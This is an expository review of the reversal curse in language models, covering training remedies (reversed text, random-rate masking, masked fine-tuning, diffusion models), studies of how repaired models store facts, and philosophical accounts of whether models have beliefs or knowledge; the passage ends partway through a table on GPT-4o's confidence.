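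Inside a successful model, the researchers found the transpose that the small matrix needed. For each relation r, they fitted a matrix M_r so that sᵀM_r o is high when o stands in that relation to s. Swapping the two people is equivalent to transposing the matrix:

sᵀM_r o = oᵀM_rᵀs

In the middle layers of the successful model, the transposed matrix for "husband" identified wives with high accuracy, but it did not in a model that had failed. Because the researchers fitted these matrices from outside the model, the result shows that the model's vectors have the right structure but not that the model uses that structure to answer.

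The family task is easier than recalling an isolated fact because all members of a family share a middle name and a surname. A question about one person therefore identifies the family, and the model only has to choose among its members. Still, a causal model trained to predict the next token answered correctly even though the training text for these families never went from a child to a parent.

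One-way recall is therefore better described as the usual result of next-token training on text that states a fact in one order than as a fixed limit of causal transformers. The BERT experiment shows that attention in both directions doesn't prevent it. The proof for three-token sentences describes this usual result well, but it doesn't extend to models whose weights or vectors connect the two directions. It is unclear how often such connections form in practice. The clear successes in recalling facts in reverse come from small models trained on invented data with thousands of matching examples, or from a fine-tuned model that had practised questions much like the test. None involves a large model that read an isolated fact in ordinary text.

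## Training changes that restore reverse recall

Most remedies for the reversal curse train a model to predict A from B. Some rearrange the training text so that B comes first. Others hide parts of the text and have the model fill them in.

### One probability, many orders

In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) explain why a model needs this practice. Let A be Daphne Barrington and B her film. Probability theory gives two ways to calculate how likely a text is to mention both:

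P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

If A means that a text mentions Barrington and B means that it names her film, P(B | A) is the probability that a text names the film given that it mentions her. Suppose 1% of texts mention Barrington, 90% of those name her film, and no other text names it. Then P(A, B) is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. P(B) is also 0.009, so P(A | B) is 1, which means that every text that names the film also mentions Barrington.

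A language model computes P(B | A) when the prompt contains her name and P(A | B) when the prompt contains the film, rather than doing this calculation. Training on texts that put her name first improves the first estimate, but nothing ensures that the second is consistent with it. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse and treat the reversal curse as one case of it. A text of ten tokens has 3,628,800 factorizations, one for each order in which a model could predict its tokens, and next-token training uses only one of them.

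Adding a copy of each text with all its tokens reversed usually doesn't provide a useful second order, because it reverses names too. To answer a question about the film, the model has to write "Daphne Barrington", but the reversed copy teaches it to write "Barrington Daphne".

Masking, which hides some tokens and trains the model to restore them, can also fall short if it always hides the same share. When it hides 15% of tokens, part of a long name usually stays visible, so the model seldom has to produce the whole name from the rest of the text. Kitouni and colleagues instead draw the share at random between 0% and 100% for each text. They compared the methods on invented pairs of keys and values, each two tokens long, and included some practice questions in the training data:

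| Training | From key to value | From value to key |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, with token-reversed copies | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
| Masking at a random rate | 100% | 100% |

A remedy can also make a model treat one-way relations as symmetric, even though "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. To test for this, the researchers trained models on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C. A model that treats every link as symmetric can't tell whether A or C is the right answer to a question about B. Models trained with random-rate masking made no such errors. Models trained on copies of the text with the entities in reverse order gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time, until the researchers added markers to show which texts were reversed.

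The gains were much smaller on real text. A small model trained with random-rate masking correctly answered 7.9% of reverse questions about Wikipedia passages, compared with 4.3% for next-token training. It did slightly worse on forward questions, at 11% compared with 14%.

### Reversed text with names intact

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, compared several ways of reversing text. This is how three of them change a shortened version of one of their examples:

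| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Word by word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Names intact | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Random segments | to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / born in Syracuse / Cruise was |

The slashes stand for a special separator token. The model trains on a mix of the original and reversed texts, still predicting one token after another. Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text to a second language, which the model can recognise by its word order.

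Keeping names intact during reversal matters more as names get longer. In a test with invented entities, word-by-word reversal led to 95.8% accuracy on reverse questions when names had two words, but 2.0% when they had five. Keeping names intact led to 100% accuracy for both lengths. For five-word names, reversing the order of random segments also led to 100% accuracy when segments could be up to five words long, but 22.7% when the limit was two.

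The method worked on a larger model too. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on invented people, and tested it with questions in the opposite order:

| Fine-tuning | Name first in training, name asked | Description first in training, description asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed copies, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversed copies, random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

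Reversing the training text while keeping only names intact did little to improve recall of descriptions, because the reversal still scrambled their words. Reversing the order of random segments of up to 25 tokens, while preserving the word order within each segment, often kept a whole description together.

The benefit of training on reversed text can be narrow. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of which began with the person's name. When the reversed copies kept names intact, a model given all six facts about a person produced the full name 99.0% of the time, but it almost never did so when given only the birth date. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other facts, so the model was trained to predict it from all of them together and never from the birth date alone. Kitouni and colleagues reached 68% on the same kind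 of question, with a smaller set of people, by using random-rate masking, which sometimes hides most of the other facts.

The model that could produce full names was right only 0.3% of the time when asked for just the surname, because it had learned to write the surname only after the first name.

In a pretraining test, the researchers trained one model with 1.4 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and others on 1 trillion tokens in both directions. They then gave each model a parent's name and allowed it ten attempts to name the parent's celebrity child. The ordinary model succeeded for 3.9% of parents. One of the models trained in both directions, whose reversed text was mostly reversed word by word and partly reversed with names intact, succeeded for 10.4%. Its average score on standard benchmarks was 47.6, compared with 49.4 for the ordinary model. A model trained on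 the same 1 trillion tokens in one direction scored 47.5, so the lower score came from training on less new text, not from the reversed text.

These results don't show that a model can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order, because the reversed copies supply the other order. But the model still has to use facts from scrambled sentences to answer questions in normal English, which takes more than repeating a memorised string.

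### Filling in blanks

A model can also learn to predict A from B without reversed text, if training hides A and leaves B visible. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with GLM, a family of models that supports both next-token training and blank infilling, in which the model restores a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides.

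Researchers fine-tuned two GLM models on statements about invented people, with each name placed before the description. After next-token training, both models scored 0% when asked to name a person from the description. After blank infilling, the smaller model scored 88% and the larger one 74%. Because the researchers changed only the training objective, this is good evidence that the objective affects reverse recall.

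BICO is a fine-tuning method for Llama models, which normally can't use later tokens. During fine-tuning, it lets the model use tokens in both directions, hides 15% of them and trains the model to restore them. About half of the training steps remain ordinary next-token prediction so that the model can still write fluently. When answering questions, the model goes back to using only earlier tokens. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 0% to 68.3% in the smaller Llama model and 71.7% in the larger one.

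BICO can restore reverse recall while masking at a fixed rate, so a fixed rate doesn't always prevent it. Its success may depend on what the models had learned in pretraining, or on the names being short. For facts with the description first, BICO made the right description more probable, but the models still hardly ever produced it exactly.

### Masked fine-tuning of ordinary models

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, got a similar effect without changing the model's attention. They prompt the model to restore a masked copy of a text and train it to produce the complete original. Each time they train on a text, they mask a different random share of its tokens, between 5% and 95%.

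Suppose the text is "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" and the masked copy hides her name. The film's title is then in the prompt, before the model has to produce her name. This trains the model to get from the film to its director, although it still predicts one token at a time from earlier tokens only.

Pan and colleagues tested this on invented people, on longer invented biographies, and on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. They scored each response by the share of the right answer's words that it contained. These are the scores on reverse questions for Llama 3.1 8B, along with those for LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size:

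| Model and training | Name-first facts | Description-first facts | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| Llama, ordinary with paraphrases | 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama, reversed copies | 12.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama, masked fine-tuning | 94.9 | 92.3 | 59.8 | 93.0 |
| LLaDA, its usual training | 91.3 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 77.8 |

The paraphrases, which kept the order of the original text, greatly improved answers to forward questions but did little for reverse ones. For the Wikipedia articles, the researchers also tried paraphrases that reordered the information, which raised the reverse score to 62.8.

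The low scores for reversed copies conflict with the results of Golovneva and colleagues. One likely reason is that Pan and colleagues trained this version without paraphrases, and it learned even the forward facts poorly. On forward questions, it scored only 63.7 for name-first facts and 11.3 for description-first facts. The comparison therefore shows that masked fine-tuning needs less varied text, but it doesn't fairly test how well reversal works once a model has learned the facts.

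Two controls suggest that the method works because the model has to restore the hidden words. When the researchers replaced the masked copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. When they hid nothing, the method failed completely, because the model could copy the text from the prompt without learning it. The main drawback is that each training step takes about twice as much computation, although the model needs fewer steps.

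### Why hiding words isn't the whole explanation

Diffusion language models such as LLaDA learn by restoring text with a random share of its tokens hidden, and they can use the words on both sides of a gap. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that this alone doesn't explain why such training should help with reverse questions. Hiding A in "A is B" gives "\_\_ is B", which teaches the model to find A when the gap comes before B. A reverse question has the form "B is \_\_", with the gap after B. The model never sees that arrangement in training, so practice with the first form needn't help with the second.

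The factorization account has the same gap. It explains how a model could learn to predict an earlier token from a later one, but a reverse question also moves A to a new place in the sentence.

The analysis fills this gap for a diffusion model with one layer. The model's score for A at a hidden position i is

score(A) = Σₖ α(i, k) · Y(A, xₖ)

Here xₖ is the token at position k, α(i, k) is the attention weight from position i to that token, and Y(A, xₖ) is how strongly the token supports A as the answer. Many current models use relative position encoding, in which the distance between two tokens affects the attention weight between them but not the information that attention copies. In such a model, Y(A, B) is the same whether B comes before or after the gap. Training on "\_\_ is B" raises Y(A, B), which the model can then use to answer "B is \_\_".

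In the small matrix for Daphne Barrington and her film, Y(A, B) corresponds to the entry in row 1, column 2, which ordinary training left at zero. Masking changes that entry because the film is visible while the model predicts the hidden name.

The stored support helps only if the model pays enough attention to B in the new arrangement. The paper proves that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, under assumptions about the model's vectors that it doesn't claim are true of real models. It also proves that training on the forward arrangement changes the shared weights in a way that improves the reverse answer, at least for small steps.

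An experiment with one-layer models tests the explanation. The researchers paired lowercase letters with uppercase ones and trained the models on sequences in which the lowercase letter always came first. They then put the uppercase letter first and asked for the lowercase one. Depending on the length of the sequence, the diffusion model was right 34% to 56% of the time, while a next-token model was never right. Changing only the position encoding made a large difference. These are the results for sequences of ten tokens:

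| Position encoding | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Rotary (relative; used in LLaDA) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi (relative; adds only a bias for distance) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

All three models had the same training objective, so the objective alone can't explain why their reverse scores differ so much. The theory predicts this ranking. The information copied from B depends on where B is when the model uses absolute positions, while reversing the order under ALiBi changes the attention score only by a constant.

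The letters are related only in that they belong together, so the experiment can't show how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child". The paper leaves that question open, as well as when shared support would lead a model to reverse a statement it shouldn't. The researchers did find that training LLaDA on parents and children in one order steadily raised the probability of the reverse answer, though it stayed below that of the forward answer.

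### Diffusion models still fail on some reverse questions

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, report much worse results for LLaDA than Pan and colleagues. They first trained it on statements such as "A's parent is B", and then on answering one form of question about the same facts. They did the same with companies and their chief executives. These are its scores on the practised question and three others:

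| Type of question | Parents | Score | Companies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Who is A's parent? | 92.0% | Who is A's CEO? | 83.7% |
| Same direction, reworded | Whose child is A? | 24.5% | Whose company is A? | 77.8% |
| Reverse | Whose parent is B? | 24.9% | What is B CEO of? | 0.4% |
| Reverse | Who is B's child? | 46.7% | What is B's company? | 0.3% |

The scores for parents are weak evidence of a reversal curse, because rewording the question without changing its direction lowered accuracy at least as much as reversing it. The scores for companies are much stronger evidence, because the model could still answer reworded questions but almost never answered reversed ones.

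The second stage of training may partly explain the gap between the two studies. It hid only the answers, so the model made 50 passes through examples that went from A to B. Pan and colleagues trained LLaDA on the texts alone. No one has tested whether this difference explains the gap.

He and colleagues blame three problems: the model learns names in fragments, the training data favours one direction, and the data rarely shows how relations are connected. In an example of the first problem, LLaDA wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" instead of "Charles Schermerhorn". Their remedy hides whole names at once and adds 200 facts in both orders and 200 examples that connect a relation to its inverse. It raised the score on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7% to 49.8%, and the scores on the two reverse questions about companies to just under 3%. These gains are small for a method aimed directly at the supposed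 causes, so the diagnosis is probably incomplete.

### Inside the repaired models

A model that answers in both directions might have stored one fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or it might have stored the forward and reverse directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of each in models trained with BERT-style masking and with the masked fine-tuning of Pan and colleagues.

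Their results for BERT and Gemma showed that neither objective restores reverse recall if training never hides the source, A. Another test showed that this limit also applies to forward questions. The researchers trained a BERT-style model on sequences of the form "A > B" and hid A and the relation at various times, but never B. Because the model saw B in every example, it learned to use B as a clue but not to produce it as an answer, and it was right 0% of the time when asked to complete "A >".

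The repaired models' reverse recall depends on the relation, not merely on an association between two words. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", although they could sometimes use "glon" to retrieve "femp" when the relation was the right way round.

To compare how the models process the two directions, the researchers recorded the activity of the MLP neurons for each forward fact and its reverse, at the point where the model has to give its answer. They then measured the cosine distance between the two activity patterns, which is 0 if the patterns point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. The patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart in every layer. In the BERT-style model, they were about as far apart as the patterns for two unrelated facts.

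Two distant patterns could still have a regular connection. In some collections of word vectors, for example, the step from "man" to "king" is nearly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If models had a similar step for reversing a fact, it should be recognisable across facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for one by calculating two kinds of difference:

Δ_rev = (fact 1) − (reverse of fact 1)

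Δ₂ = (fact 1) − (fact 2)

Fact 2 had the same source, had the same relation, or was unrelated. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates vectors with one flat boundary, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. Guessing would be right half the time.

After masked fine-tuning, the probe couldn't distinguish the step to a fact's reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. In the BERT-style model, the probe mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that both models probably store the two directions as separate entries. It is less clear which model groups facts by source more strongly. The distances suggest that the model with masked fine-tuning does, but the researchers interpret the probe's results as showing that the BERT-style model does.

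They acknowledge that a linear probe can't rule out a systematic nonlinear link between a fact and its reverse. It can miss some linear links too. Suppose a model represents each fact with two numbers, one for each person, and reverses the fact by swapping them:

| Fact | Reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | (2, 5) | (3, −3) |
| (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (−3, 3) |

The same rule reverses both facts, but the differences point in opposite directions and average to zero, so a linear probe would find no consistent step. The transposed matrices that other researchers found in small models trained on invented families are not a fixed step either.

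The distances have a similar weakness. A model starts from different information in each direction and produces a different answer, so its neurons could behave very differently even if both answers came from the same stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that if both directions used the same stored fact, they should still be closer together than unrelated facts are. That is reasonable, but their results only suggest that the model stores two entries.

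The small matrix shows why correct answers can't settle the question. If we leave out Uriah Hawthorne and add a link from the film back to Daphne Barrington, we get

```
W = | 0  1 |
    | 1  0 |
```

This matrix gives the right answer to both questions, but it stores the two directions in separate entries. If we change the 1 in the top right to 0, the model can no longer retrieve the director from the film, but it can still retrieve the film from the director. If the model used a single entry for both directions, setting it to 0 would remove both answers.

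Correct answers in both directions therefore don't show that a model has stored a fact once, which matters for whether we should say that it knows one fact or has learned two associations. A more direct test would edit the forward answer in a model trained to recall facts in reverse, then check whether the reverse answer changes too. If it stays the same, the two directions are stored at least partly separately, but if it changes, they probably share some stored information, unless the edit has damaged everything the model stores about the person.

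## What accounts of belief and knowledge require of a model's internals

Suppose a model stores one entry that leads from Daphne Barrington to the film she directed and another that leads from the film to her. Does it have one belief about who directed the film, two, or none? The answer depends on what a belief is, and especially on whether a believer's internal workings matter in themselves or only because of the behaviour they produce.

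### Interpretationism

Interpretationists ask how we could work out what a complete stranger believes. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this task radical interpretation in 1973. The interpreter sees only the stranger's behaviour and has to work out the stranger's beliefs, desires and language at once.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two assumptions that Donald Davidson thought anyone interpreting a stranger's speech has to make. The first, the principle of charity, is that the stranger is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, because otherwise nothing would connect the stranger's words to the world. The second is that the stranger's beliefs form a coherent system, so an isolated "belief" that fits with none of the others wouldn't be a belief. Interpretationists hold that having beliefs consists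 in being open to this kind of interpretation, so they treat these assumptions as more than practical tips for detecting beliefs.

Dennett defends the view by pointing to what it helps us explain. In principle, we could predict a chess program's next move from the electrical states of the computer, but we would miss what it has in common with very differently built programs that would also move a threatened queen. Chalmers (2025) argues similarly in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a purely computational explanation of an AI system might predict what the system does without showing why, and could miss generalisations.

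On this view, the evidence that a model believes Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother would be a broad pattern of behaviour. The model should name her however the question is worded, reject the claim that someone else is his mother, and use the fact when it helps with another task. Whether the fact is stored in one MLP layer or several matters only if it affects what the model does.

Behavioral evidence of belief is harder to collect from a model than from a person. To find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely, we can offer a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. A model can't receive the dollar, and the offer may not affect its choice. Companies also train their assistants to give answers that users like, so an answer may reflect that training instead of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein added in 2024 that models acted almost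 entirely through text and did no long-term planning. Models now work as agents on long tasks, which reduces this problem because a plan that depends on a fact is better evidence of belief than a quiz answer.

Interpreters can also consider what is inside the system. David Lewis's 1974 version of the task starts from all the physical facts about the person being interpreted. Chalmers suggests a version for neural networks that starts from the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Research on recall would then be evidence about belief, but a stored link would count only as part of the best interpretation of the whole system.

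### Dispositionalism

Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief is a profile of dispositions. Someone who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother tends to name her when asked, to infer that she has a son, and to feel surprised when a magazine gives another name. Nobody has every disposition in the profile, and a believer only has to match it well enough.

The view is strongest when people match a profile only in part. Suppose a woman tells everyone that her dentist has moved, but drives to the old address before every appointment. Once we know how she speaks, drives and reacts, it is hard to see what further fact would settle whether she really believes the dentist has moved. Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between believing".

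Chalmers applies this idea to language models. If a model consistently gives the same answer, this suggests a belief, which is true or false depending on whether the answer is right. If its answer changes with the prompt, it may be in between, like the model that completes one sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and another with "Hamburg".

A dispositionalist therefore wants scores for many kinds of question, not one overall score. Internals matter indirectly, because the weights determine how the model would respond to prompts that nobody has tried. If we know that the model's recall of a fact depends on a link from the subject's name, we can predict which untested questions it will get wrong. But on this view, two models with the same dispositions have the same beliefs, even if they store them differently.

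The human profile also includes feelings such as surprise, which may require consciousness. Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, "belief*", that sets aside consciousness, so we can ask whether a model believes something without deciding whether it feels anything.

### Representational realism

Jerry Fodor defended a demanding form of representational realism, on which believing something means having a sentence in an internal language that plays the causal role of a belief. *Belief and Cognitive Architecture* describes how he supported this view with the classical theory of cognition, which holds that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we should expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. Beliefs also cause actions that make sense given their content, and symbols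 with both a meaning and a physical form could explain how.

Other realists don't require sentences, but they must still explain what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. According to Chalmers, most theories appeal to information, use or both. A state carries information about cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present. It has the right use if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Causal tracing tests almost only for use, because it looks for the states that bring back the answer "Paris".

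Othello-GPT, a small model, meets both conditions. According to Beckmann and Queloz, researchers trained it only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Simple classifiers could read the contents of all 64 squares from its activations almost perfectly. When researchers changed the representation of a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. A realist can reasonably call this representation a belief-like state about the position. But the model builds it from the moves in its prompt, so it is better evidence about in-context information than about facts stored in the weights.

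Herrmann and Levinstein look for something more general, an internal marker that distinguishes true statements from false ones. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to some degree:

- Accuracy: it should mostly be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should be logically consistent and stay the same when we reword a statement without changing its meaning.
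- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier is detecting truth. An earlier classifier seemed to detect truth from a model's activations, with more than 80% accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. It had apparently found a feature that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not". Coherence isn't enough on its own either, because a marker for what most Westerners believe would be about as consistent as a marker for truth.

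Some evidence for use comes from experiments in which researchers reversed a supposed truth marker to see whether the model's true-or-false judgements got worse. The evidence on uniformity is less favourable, since in one study even positive and negated statements about cities seemed to have different markers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs in some sense. They include uniformity because a marker that worked differently for every subject would be of little use to researchers. This makes uniformity desirable but gives no reason to think that belief requires it.

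A truth marker is also different from the mechanism that recalls facts. A link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris can produce the right answer even if the model marks no statement as true. Conversely, a model could pass the coherence test by marking both "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" as true, yet fail to produce his name when given hers.

### The argument from distributed storage

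The best-known argument that a neural network might have no beliefs comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990). In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they argue that if human memory works like certain neural networks, beliefs don't exist. They take no position on whether human memory does work that way.

Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for three assumptions people ordinarily make about beliefs. These are that beliefs have meanings, that they cause other beliefs and actions, and that they are discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

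Discrete beliefs can also have separate effects. Suppose a butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. We normally assume there is a fact about whether he relied on the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

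To show how a network could lack such states, they trained a very small one, Network A, to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs", which was not among the 16.

No part of Network A represents the fact that dogs have fur. Many of its weights contribute to every answer, and each weight helps to store many facts. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored fact played a part in a particular answer, though we can ask this about Clouseau's beliefs. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more. The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added sentence.

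Ordinary psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in some important way. Networks A and B both store this information, as would countless other networks, but Ramsey and colleagues also argue that these networks share no feature that a theory of networks could pick out.

A theory can be wrong even if the things it describes exist. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's account of the planets, but he still held that there were planets. But when chemists gave up caloric, a fluid that was supposed to explain heat, they found nothing in the new theory to identify it with. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric, though they admit there is no exact test for such cases.

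Their conclusion applies only to networks that store information in a widely distributed way, have hidden units with no clear meaning, and are meant to explain thinking itself. If a network only describes the hardware on which some other kind of thinking runs, beliefs could still exist at the level of that thinking.

Interpretationists can reject the argument's starting assumption. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that arguments of this kind treat everyday psychology as a theory that a better theory could replace. If talk of belief describes patterns in behaviour, it implies nothing about discrete parts inside the head, so Network A doesn't count against it. Chalmers also holds that a system can have beliefs even if its architecture isn't built around them. The argument is therefore mainly a problem for representational realists.

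### Do language models have discrete states?

Language models also spread information over many weights, but this doesn't make their facts inseparable. In the small matrix W = baᵀ + dcᵀ, each fact is a separate term even when its key involves every neuron. Subtracting baᵀ removes Daphne Barrington's film, but the matrix still returns Uriah Hawthorne's composition. Ramsey and colleagues consider a similar objection, that a network might store its facts separately in a way that isn't obvious. Network A had only four hidden units for 16 sentences, so it had little room to store them separately, whereas a large model has thousands of neurons in each layer.

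The meaningless hidden units are also less of a problem than they seemed in 1990, because combinations of neurons may have a clear meaning even though single neurons often don't. Chalmers describes how researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break Claude 3 Sonnet's activations into 34 million features. Just under half seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Most of these features represent concepts, but a belief needs a complete proposition. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

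Localized editing seems to support the view that models have discrete beliefs. A ROME edit can change where a model places the Space Needle and leave most similar landmarks where they were, much as Henry forgets only where the keys are. But edits often disturb other facts about the same subject. They also show only that a model can hold a fact as a fairly discrete state, which leaves open whether training stores facts this way.

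Redundant storage need not undermine discreteness. A person who writes the same appointment in two diaries has two separate records of it, and either could be what gets them there on time. A more serious problem is that an answer can depend on neurons tied to one wording of the question and on attention heads whose output does not depend on the subject. When a model answers "Italy" to a question about which country the Colosseum is in, the stored states that caused the answer may be numerous and include some that have nothing to do with the Colosseum.

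Even so, researchers can measure how much each component contributed, so the question makes sense here, although Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense for Network A. Language models seem to lie somewhere between a card index and Network A, and their position may vary from fact to fact. A realist who requires discrete states should therefore decide case by case, and might conclude that a model believes some of the facts it can recite but not others.

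Some evidence also counts against the claim that networks with the same information have nothing in common. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Yuan and Søgaard, who trained several larger language models on Othello and found that they represented the board internally in very similar ways despite their different architectures. But Othello has a fixed board and exact rules, so there may be fewer ways to represent a position than to represent the fact that dogs have fur.

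### Standing beliefs in the weights

Othello-GPT represents the board only while it processes a game, but most of a person's beliefs aren't active at any given moment. Philosophers call active beliefs occurrent and standing ones dispositional. In a brief remark, Chalmers assigns occurrent attitudes to a network's activations and dispositional ones to its weights.

In Beckmann's example, the link between Michael Jordan and basketball stays in the weights, and an active representation of Jordan triggers it. Research on belief in language models has mostly ignored this kind of belief, concentrating instead on activations, where classifiers can look for beliefs. The proposal also gives a realist somewhere to locate a belief that lasts from one prompt to the next.

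Beckmann leaves the details to future work. One difficulty is how to tell recall from pattern detection, since the algebra is the same for both. Beckmann's suggested test, whether a single input contributes most of the weight behind an output k, comes down to a ratio:

CR(k) = maxᵢ |w(i, k)| / Σᵢ |w(i, k)|

Here w(i, k) is the weight from input feature i to output feature k. In the small matrix, only Daphne Barrington's vector leads to her film, so the ratio for the film is 1, which suggests recall. If four inputs contributed equally, the ratio would be 0.25, which would suggest pattern detection. If trained models have no clear boundary between high and low ratios, it may be up to us which weights we describe as storing beliefs. An interpretationist could accept that more easily than a realist could.

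There are also too many beliefs for each to have its own weights. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. If someone knows who Tom Cruise's mother is, they also believe that she isn't a building, even if they have never considered it. At most, the weights could store a core of beliefs from which the model derives the rest. Whether the model has the derived beliefs then depends on how well it draws inferences, which is a property of the whole model's behaviour.

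A link also doesn't show what attitude a model has towards its content. A model presumably links Sherlock Holmes to Baker Street much as it links Britain's prime minister to Downing Street, but we wouldn't want to say it believes Holmes lived there. Beckmann notes that stored associations can be false, but a false belief is different from fiction that nobody believes. Something else in the model would have to mark the difference, perhaps a truth marker of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein describe.

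The proposal also separates belief from behaviour more sharply than the other accounts. When a prompt repeats the claim that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually answers Oslo, although its internal vector for England often still favours the right answer. If the weights hold the belief, the model still believes that the capital is London but fails to express it. A dispositionalist would count the false answers against the belief and the model's right answers to ordinary prompts in its favour.

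### From belief to knowledge

Definitions of knowledge differ in what they require beyond belief. Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions to language models and tried some of them on Llama 3 8B. Their test fact was that platypuses are mammals, which the model correctly affirmed.

| Definition | What it requires besides a true answer | Does the model know the fact? |
|---|---|---|
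| True belief, strictly defined | Belief in everything that follows from the fact, and in nothing that contradicts it | No |
| Justified true belief | Support from training text or sound reasoning | Yes |
| Knowledge as a basic state | A place in the model's store of knowledge | Yes, if the store is simply whatever the model states |
| Intellectual virtue | A belief that results only from aiming at the truth | Not tested |
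| Predictive accuracy | Probable belief in the relevant consequences | Yes |

The model failed the strict definition because its answers that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. It passed the looser predictive definition because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model's answer listed the platypus's fur and milk and described monotremes as egg-laying mammals. They accepted this as a justification.

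The failure is less clear than the table suggests. People also say that mammals don't lay eggs, usually as a generalisation with exceptions. On that reading, the model didn't contradict itself. The strict definition also requires belief in everything that follows from a fact, which no person could manage. It seems closer to defining understanding than knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz describe understanding as grasping how facts fit together, and at its highest level as grasping a principle that unifies them. In one of their examples, a small model first memorised sums in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. At that stage, it arguably knew many sums without understanding addition. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it learned a general method and could solve sums it had never seen.

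The verdict that the belief is justified is weak for a different reason. The model produced its explanation after it had given the answer in a separate test, and Chalmers warns that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents how it reached its answer. If the model simply retrieved a link from platypuses to mammals, its remarks about fur and milk would show that it can defend the claim, but not that it believes the claim for those reasons. Some philosophers would accept that as justification, since people often defend beliefs whose origins they have forgotten. Others require the belief to be based on the reasons, so to satisfy them we would need to know which internal states produced the answer.

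Another approach is to test whether a model's confidence responds properly to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o science questions along with different kinds of evidence and asked how confident it was. These are the averages for 200 questions:

| Evidence in the prompt | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Good evidence | 98.6% | 91.5% |
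| Conflicting evidence | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Right answer for a bad reason | 90.2% | 88.0% |

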